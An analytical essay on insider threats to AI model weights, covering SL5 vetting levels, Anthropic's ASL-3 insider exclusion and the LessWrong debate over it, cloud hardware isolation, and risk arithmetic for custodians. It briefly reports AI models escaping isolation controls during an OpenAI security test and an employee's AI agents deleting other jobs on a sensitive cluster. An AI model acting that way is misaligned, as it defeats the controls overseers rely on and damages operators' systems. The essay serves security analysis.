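The enclave developer is the hardest role to assign a vetting level. A well-designed system never gives this person access to the weights, so a level based on access would be fairly low, but one based on the damage they could do would be near the top. RAND's SL4 has the same difficulty, because it calls for a program like the US one for checking the reliability of nuclear weapons personnel, but only for staff with direct access to the weights.

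The Red Zone rules might unintentionally determine how strictly the enclave's developers are vetted. If they write its code on the SL5 network, they must work in a Red Zone, so each needs either SenL-5 or a custodian's constant escort. A company with 200 such engineers would then have to vet nearly all of them as custodians, although the draft reserves that level for people who look after weights. The company could instead let them write the code on ordinary computers elsewhere and bring it in through the screening area for outside data. The draft would then not require a high SenL for them, and the check on their work would depend on whoever tested and signed it.

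The sensitivity levels also apply to each position separately, so a company could classify every position correctly without noticing that one engineer holds several. The draft requires a review of each position every year and whenever its duties change significantly. That would help if someone reported that an engineer had taken over the builds from a colleague who left.

The draft also assigns levels to outside developers, which is practical for a contractor's staff but unworkable for the thousands of people who contribute to Linux. An AI model that writes enclave code can't be vetted as a person can, so the controls that still apply to it are testing, signing and the limit on outgoing data.

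### What a private company can find out

Thiergart and colleagues list whether private vetting is adequate as one of the draft's three most important open questions. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but doubt that it is enough against the attacker they assume.

One reason is that government investigators can consult intelligence and police files that a company will never see. Lying on the real SF-86 is also a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to a private employer will usually just lose the job.

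A company can't solve this by getting clearances for its staff. According to a separate RAND guide, an applicant needs a sponsoring government agency and an official need for classified information. Model weights are private property and ordinarily aren't classified, so an enclave developer has no such need. The draft suggests that the government could help through classified contracts, sharing information with companies, or new legal powers.

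Employment and privacy law limits what a company may do with its staff. The draft says monitoring may not be feasible in California or Illinois, citing California's laws on personal data and background reports and the Illinois law on biometric data. The California limits matter because Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

The 2026 SL5 draft standard also leaves open how to screen foreign nationals and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent level. Records from other countries may be unavailable or unreliable, and US law restricts hiring decisions based on citizenship or national origin. An employee with a clean record could still give in if a foreign government threatened their relatives, and RAND cites reports of Russia coercing Ukrainians this way. For this reason, RAND's SL5 includes personal protection and counterintelligence support for people who handle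 sensitive material, which may help an honest employee under pressure more than another screening questionnaire would.

### How much a clearance proves

Government vetting has sometimes failed to catch spies for years. RAND's examples of spies include Ana Montes, who worked at the US Defense Intelligence Agency from 1985 and passed secrets to Cuba until her arrest in 2001, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. Both held high clearances. Hanssen worked in counterintelligence, so he was well placed to learn whom his colleagues suspected.

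Cases like these show that a skilled insider can pass repeated checks for longer than any large AI company has existed in its present form. They don't show how well clearances work overall, because nobody can count the people whom vetting rejected or deterred.

Colleagues sometimes notice what a background check misses. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 percent of the cases, someone had noticed worrying behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest. This supports training staff to report concerns, but in more than 60 percent of the cases nobody is known to have noticed anything, and the figures exclude people who were never caught.

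The government vetting system is also still changing. *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, an official progress report, describes a reform that began in 2018 and that the current administration is "revitalizing" to deliver what it originally promised. One of the four goals adopted in June 2025 is to fill jobs faster, so an AI company that waited for government vetting would be relying on a process that the government itself considers too slow.

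### What developers say, and what outsiders can check

The draft's acknowledgments name Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and someone who formerly held that post at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in the document, and being named doesn't commit their employers to adopting it.

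Some of the Anthropic controls mentioned earlier resemble parts of the draft. Anthropic reported that it already uses two-party authorization, but it has only committed to keeping central records of development work. Neither statement is independent confirmation that one administrator can't release a key alone.

OpenAI directed its 2026 statements more at governments. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It also describes an incident in which OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards during a security test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure. This account of a failed control is in some ways more informative than a promise, because it shows what the company had in place. It does not show how OpenAI vets or supervises the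 people who approve code.

For Google DeepMind, a former security chief's name in the acknowledgments is weaker evidence than the other two companies' statements. It doesn't show whether DeepMind screens its enclave developers or requires two people to change a key policy. Ranking the three companies fairly would require the same facts about each, and their public statements cover different topics.

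*Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but noted that none of this is publicly stated. If the estimate is right, many developers were only beginning to implement the level at which RAND first plans for dishonest employees, and were still far from having the draft's custodians. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers, so some of the draft's rules may soon be tested in practice.

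A test in RAND's SL3 would provide better evidence. The company hires a skilled outside team and gives it the system's design, the code and an employee's credentials. For an enclave, the team could use a single policy administrator's login to try to get the data key released to an unapproved program, then repeat the attempt as a build engineer and as a developer. The company could publish whether each attempt succeeded without explaining how its defenses work.

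Nothing obliges a company to do this or to follow the draft, which is a voluntary first version. Even a company that adopted it would certify its own Red Zones, through its chief security officer or a site manager. The draft raises the question of whether this provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification is particularly awkward for insider risk because the person who signs the certificate is also an insider.

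Some writers want the government to take over part of the security work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program with personnel security as one of its five areas. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher's *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) argues that the security of these companies is a national security responsibility and shouldn't be treated as a private business decision.

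A RAND report outlines four ways to organize the checking. The government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or it could authorize developers that want to sell to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify its members. Or companies could keep regulating themselves, with intelligence and technical advice from the government. The last option would be the quickest to start and could give companies some of the information that private vetting lacks, but each company would still vouch for its own custodians.

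## The dispute over Anthropic's insider standard, and whether isolation lowers total risk

Anthropic's published security standard excludes the insiders with the most access to the company's model weights. In November 2025 this exclusion led to an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, about whether staff at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take Anthropic's models. The exclusion matters to any developer that isolates its weights, because isolation leaves the remaining access with a few insiders.

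### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

The stated aim of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Habryka, who runs LessWrong, quoted the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, but Anthropic considered "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders to be out of scope for ASL-3". It counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process weights, or could request temporary access.

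Habryka's argument ran as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear to run Claude in many of their ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team unlimited physical access to a server and have the records altered to hide it.
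4. A competent team with that access could read the weights, because the server has to decrypt them.
5. Anthropic was therefore exposed to an attacker that its own policy covered.

For the fourth step, Habryka cited the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, reasoning that Anthropic wouldn't call for these protections if its data centers already had them.

Habryka did not think a theft was likely. He put the chance that one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would try within a year at about 6 percent. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that Microsoft would lose far more if it got caught than it could gain, and that its executives would go to prison. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, a theft raised the chance of having it by 10 percentage points,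 and the chance of getting caught was 10 percent. The theft would then add 3 percent to the company's value on average, so it would pay unless getting caught cost more than 30 percent of that value. The loss could easily be larger, and the calculation leaves out the executives' risk of prison.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud it uses and had made no exceptions, but could not discuss particular partners. Clinton later pointed out that sophisticated insiders are excluded. Another Anthropic employee agreed that Habryka's scenario was out of scope, and cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to support counting people outside the company as insiders.

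Either reading of "sophisticated insider" creates a problem for Anthropic. Habryka estimated that if the term covers everyone who can reach the machines, the exclusion applies to 2,000 to 3,000 people. Readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and thought that most of them worked at Anthropic. Under that reading, a data center manager without that authorization is not excluded, so Anthropic has promised to withstand an attack by that manager. The employee guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but was "not personally confident of that".

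One commenter argued that Anthropic may not be highly protected against ordinary criminals either if the exclusion covers a large share of its technical staff. Criminal groups typically break in by hacking an employee and using that employee's access.

Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the policy listed internal employees as a group and did not extend the word "insider" to a partner's staff. Whether anyone could have taken the weights depends on contracts and server designs that Anthropic keeps confidential.

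### Amazon's no-operator-access design

The best technical reply to Habryka came from a commenter who described Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers. Amazon designed it for "zero operator access", meaning no employee of any rank can reach customers' data. It has no administrator account with unrestricted access, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims".

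This is good evidence that an ordinary dishonest technician could not log in to the machines. Habryka had assumed that data center executives probably could, but the Nitro design rules that out if it works as Amazon describes.

NCC Group's review is weaker evidence that the system would withstand a team that takes a server apart, because it covered the architecture, concentrating on logins, administrative commands and the way Amazon installs software, and did not include attacks on the hardware. The cheap memory devices described earlier have since been used to break enclaves from several makers. A commenter in the thread argued that even a mildly sophisticated team could read the weights if it had unlimited access to a typical rack.

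Nitro servers run only software that Amazon has tested and signed. Technicians can no longer get at a customer's weights, but the engineers who write and sign that software still could, so an executive who wanted the weights would do better to recruit those engineers. NCC Group's review also covered only Amazon. Habryka was most worried about Microsoft, whose data centers had a poorer reputation for security, but put this in a postscript because the evidence was weak.

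### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic added the exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history (Anthropic, 2026).

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the original reason. ASL-3 was a response to models that could help large numbers of people make weapons, and those people were more likely to get such help by bypassing a model's safeguards than by stealing its weights. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore did not "significantly affect the risk level".

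In 2025 Anthropic considered protection against sophisticated insiders unnecessary. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company still kept them out of scope, but now because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The 2025 reason also fits poorly with Clinton's 2026 argument that leaked weights would reverse the defenders' advantage, since a single employee could leak them.

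The exclusion was still in place in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. It expected theft to become more tempting as it closed the easier ways to use a model without restrictions, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly. It listed ten controls on its weights but withheld caveats about six of them and did not say which six.

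The current policy no longer defines ASL-3 by a list of required controls, but Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as the existing ones. Corporate espionage teams were still in scope in the February report. Its definition of sophisticated insiders still left unclear whether a cloud company's staff are insiders, although the employee who debated Habryka had offered to push for clearer wording.

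Anthropic recommends much stricter rules to the whole industry for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Under these rules, even malicious insiders with the highest access should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Preventing this would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone. The recommendations also exempt companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime from having to treat each other as threats to their weights. This bears on Habryka's scenario because, if Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow its own advice without defending against their executives.

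Anthropic's definition also has the same weakness as the access-based vetting levels described earlier. Someone who writes an enclave's loader might never touch a system that processes weights, and would then count as a "basic" insider, the kind that ASL-3 is supposed to guard against.

### Fewer people, or better targets

Suppose a company isolates its weights so well that the number of people who can leak them falls from 1,000 to 20. The starting figure is realistic, since RAND's researchers understood that hundreds or thousands of people had full read access to the weights at some leading developers. The company can vet 20 people thoroughly, pay them well and review every command they type, which it couldn't do for 1,000. It is also much less likely to miss an odd request when only 20 people can make one.

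But a group of 20 also gives an attacker fewer people to target. Job titles and conference talks may reveal who they are, and an intelligence service could study each of them for years. The SL5 draft plans for attackers with up to $1 billion, which is $50 million for each of the 20 people or $1 million for each of the 1,000. A failure may also expose more if several models share one loader, signing key or policy administrator.

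The comparison of budgets is somewhat misleading, because an attacker needs only one recruit and can choose the easiest. A group of 1,000 is more likely than a group of 20 to include somebody deep in debt or furious with a manager. The damage from one failure was also severe before isolation, when any of the 1,000 could copy the whole file. Isolation increases that damage only where models that used to be protected separately now share the same protection, and a company can avoid this by using separate keys and administrators for its most dangerous models.

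Expert opinion leans toward isolation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. It ranked enclaves for weights, code and data as the fourth most important priority in the field, but not among the six most cost-effective. Irregular, which co-wrote the white paper on confidential inference, helped design the study and disclosed that it might profit from the recommendations.

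### An illustrative calculation

If each of n people has the same independent chance p of turning dishonest in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Nobody knows the real value of p, so these figures are only illustrations:

| People able to leak the weights | Yearly chance for each person | Dishonest people needed | Yearly chance of having enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | One | 9.5% |
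| 20 | 0.01% | One | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.5% (1 in 200) | One | 9.5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | Two | 0.45% |

If members of both groups are equally likely to turn malicious, the smaller group is almost fifty times safer. The two groups are equally dangerous only if each member of the smaller one is fifty times as likely to turn malicious as a member of the larger one.

That would require all the danger to move from the large group to the small one. At a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 people, a group of 1,000 produces one dishonest insider every ten years on average. For 20 people to produce as many, each person among the other 980 who would have been recruited or acted on a grudge would have to be replaced by one among the 20. A foreign intelligence service might well redirect its recruiters to the 20, but an engineer's anger doesn't transfer to a custodian when the engineer loses access to the weights.

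Most of the 20 were probably among the original 1,000, because somebody already administered the servers and keys. Isolation gives new power mainly to the people who write and approve the enclave's code, and it removes access from hundreds of others. Concentration is therefore a concern only to the extent that attackers target the remaining people harder. They probably will, but a fiftyfold increase in effort seems unlikely unless the target is a top priority for a major state.

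Even if each of the 20 people is fifty times as likely to turn, requiring two people cuts the risk from 9.5 percent to 0.45 percent. The 0.45 percent figure overstates the danger in one respect, because two dishonest employees also have to find each other, and either might approach an honest colleague who reports them. But an outside recruiter who has won over both can introduce them.

### When one cause reaches several people

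The 0.45 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that custodians are compromised independently. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year that a single event gives an attacker two approvals, the yearly risk rises to about 1.4 percent, roughly three times the original figure. For example, two custodians might use the same approval software on infected laptops or report to the same dishonest manager, or a government might threaten relatives of both.

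Adding approvers doesn't help much against such an event. If a theft needed three people out of 20, the risk from independent causes would fall to about 0.013 percent, but if the same event could affect all three, the total risk would still be about 1 percent. A company would gain more by choosing two approvers with different managers and different software than by adding a third from the same team.

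Habryka compared a theft of weights to the Volkswagen emissions fraud to show that executives sometimes take enormous legal risks. The fraud is also a reason not to assume that insiders decide independently whether to join a scheme. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with hidden software that turned the emission controls fully on only during tests, and engineers and managers kept it secret for years. If ten employees had each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of joining such a scheme, the chance of all ten joining would have been about 1 in 10²³. The real chance was far higher because they worked for the same company and were under pressure to meet the same targets.

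### What known insiders have done

There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer's employee stealing the weights of its most capable model. The best-known cases involve other secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China, which made Ding appear to be at work. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking confidential files about its Grok models.

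The two weight leaks RAND mentioned involved people outside the companies that developed the models. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted it online within about a week. Mistral blamed its leak in early 2024 on an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had given the files to people they could not supervise, so these leaks are evidence for reducing the number of people who can copy weights.

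A 2026 incident at Anthropic also began with outsiders who had legitimate access to something else. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key, and for about two weeks could use Anthropic's models, including one the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach the weights.

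Cases from other fields show more clearly what people in the remaining roles can do. Edward Snowden, a system administrator working for a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied many secret documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. The agency had about 1,000 system administrators, and its director responded with a plan to cut that number by about 90 percent and require two people for some sensitive work. An organization with long experience of spies therefore chose to concentrate access, though this doesn't prove that the plan worked.

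Watching a small group closely doesn't work if its members run the monitoring. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment company Ubiquiti, had administrator access to its Amazon cloud account. In December 2020 he copied confidential data and shortened how long the company kept some of its logs. The next month he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded nearly $2 million. He also joined the team responding to the theft. Investigators identified him partly because a brief internet failure had exposed his home connection.

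Eddie Tipton is the closest match to an author of enclave code. He was the information security director of an association of US state lotteries and wrote the program that drew winning numbers on locked, isolated computers. An outside laboratory had approved the program, which contained extra code that made the numbers predictable on a few days of the year. Tipton and several accomplices won prizes in multiple states from 2005 onward. Investigators caught him only after a $16.5 million prize went unclaimed and they released a store's video of the person buying the ticket.

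Public logging has exposed misuse of signing authority at least once. In 2015, employees of the security company Symantec issued test certificates for Google's websites without Google's permission. Google found one in a public certificate log, and Symantec dismissed the staff responsible. They apparently meant no harm, but a thief with the same authority could have impersonated Google, and the log would have revealed that too.

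These cases can't show how often insiders turn dishonest, because successful thieves remain unknown and nobody counts the honest employees. But Snowden, Sharp and Tipton all appear to have acted on their own initiative, and isolation stops people like them if it takes away their access. Sharp and Tipton also show that a trusted specialist can hide a crime better than an ordinary employee. A smaller group is therefore safer mainly if people outside it check its work.

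Such checks can be incomplete even at a company that takes them seriously. ai.rud.is describes a case in which Anthropic did not log or automatically monitor an employee's use of AI agents. The agents deleted many other jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic learned of it from the damage. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents, but its automated monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters.

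### Orders from senior leaders

A chief executive can order two custodians to act, so neither has to be dishonest. The order could also look legitimate. For example, the executive could tell both the policy administrator and the signer that an important customer needs a special image by Friday, and both might approve it in good faith. Dividing work among employees is a safeguard only if they can refuse, which is doubtful when one person decides their pay and can replace them.

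A developer needs some protection against its own leaders, but it also needs protection against a custodian who refuses their orders and locks everyone out. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give the passwords to the city's main network to his supervisors, whom he considered unqualified. Nobody else could administer the network for 12 days, until Childs, by then in jail, gave the passwords to the mayor. A jury later convicted him, and he received a four-year sentence.

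The company could instead require the custodians to get the agreement of someone the chief executive can't dismiss. An outside organization could hold one share of the key, or an outside reader of the policy log could have the power to block changes. The board should also hear immediately when the company replaces a custodian, and a new custodian should have to wait before approving anything. Otherwise a leader could dismiss two people who refused and appoint two who would agree.

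Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous way to report violations. A complaint about the executive in charge of the policy must go to at least one board member, but the policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. Reporting also helps only if the employees involved recognize that something is wrong before the weights are stolen.

The same reasoning applies to cloud companies. Amazon's design takes power away from individual operators, but an Amazon executive could order the people who write, sign and install the Nitro software to cooperate. They might recognize an order to copy a customer's data as a crime, but they would have more trouble recognizing a harmless-looking change as part of a larger plan.

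### Copies that isolation doesn't cover

The calculation with 20 people assumed that nobody else could reach the weights. But an inference enclave doesn't protect readable copies on training servers or in research tools. Suppose 200 researchers can still reach those copies. At the rate of 1 in 10,000, the company's yearly risk falls from 9.5 percent to about 2.2 percent, not 0.2 percent, and the researchers account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

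Anthropic was already planning for this problem in 2024. Its plans, which are on the same page as its version history, included research tools that give no direct access to weights, temporary permissions in place of permanent ones, and fake weights to attract and expose thieves. In February 2026 it considered studying whether enclaves could protect models throughout research and development, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). By April it had chosen two other projects: a mock research environment under extreme security and a way to verify which weights produced an output.

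Anthropic is also building its own data centers, and in October it added their physical security to its goals. The technicians there will work for Anthropic or its contractors, so they will probably count as insiders even on Habryka's reading.

In the example, removing 100 researchers' access would lower the total risk more than removing all 20 custodians, unless each custodian had become more than five times as likely to turn malicious as each researcher.
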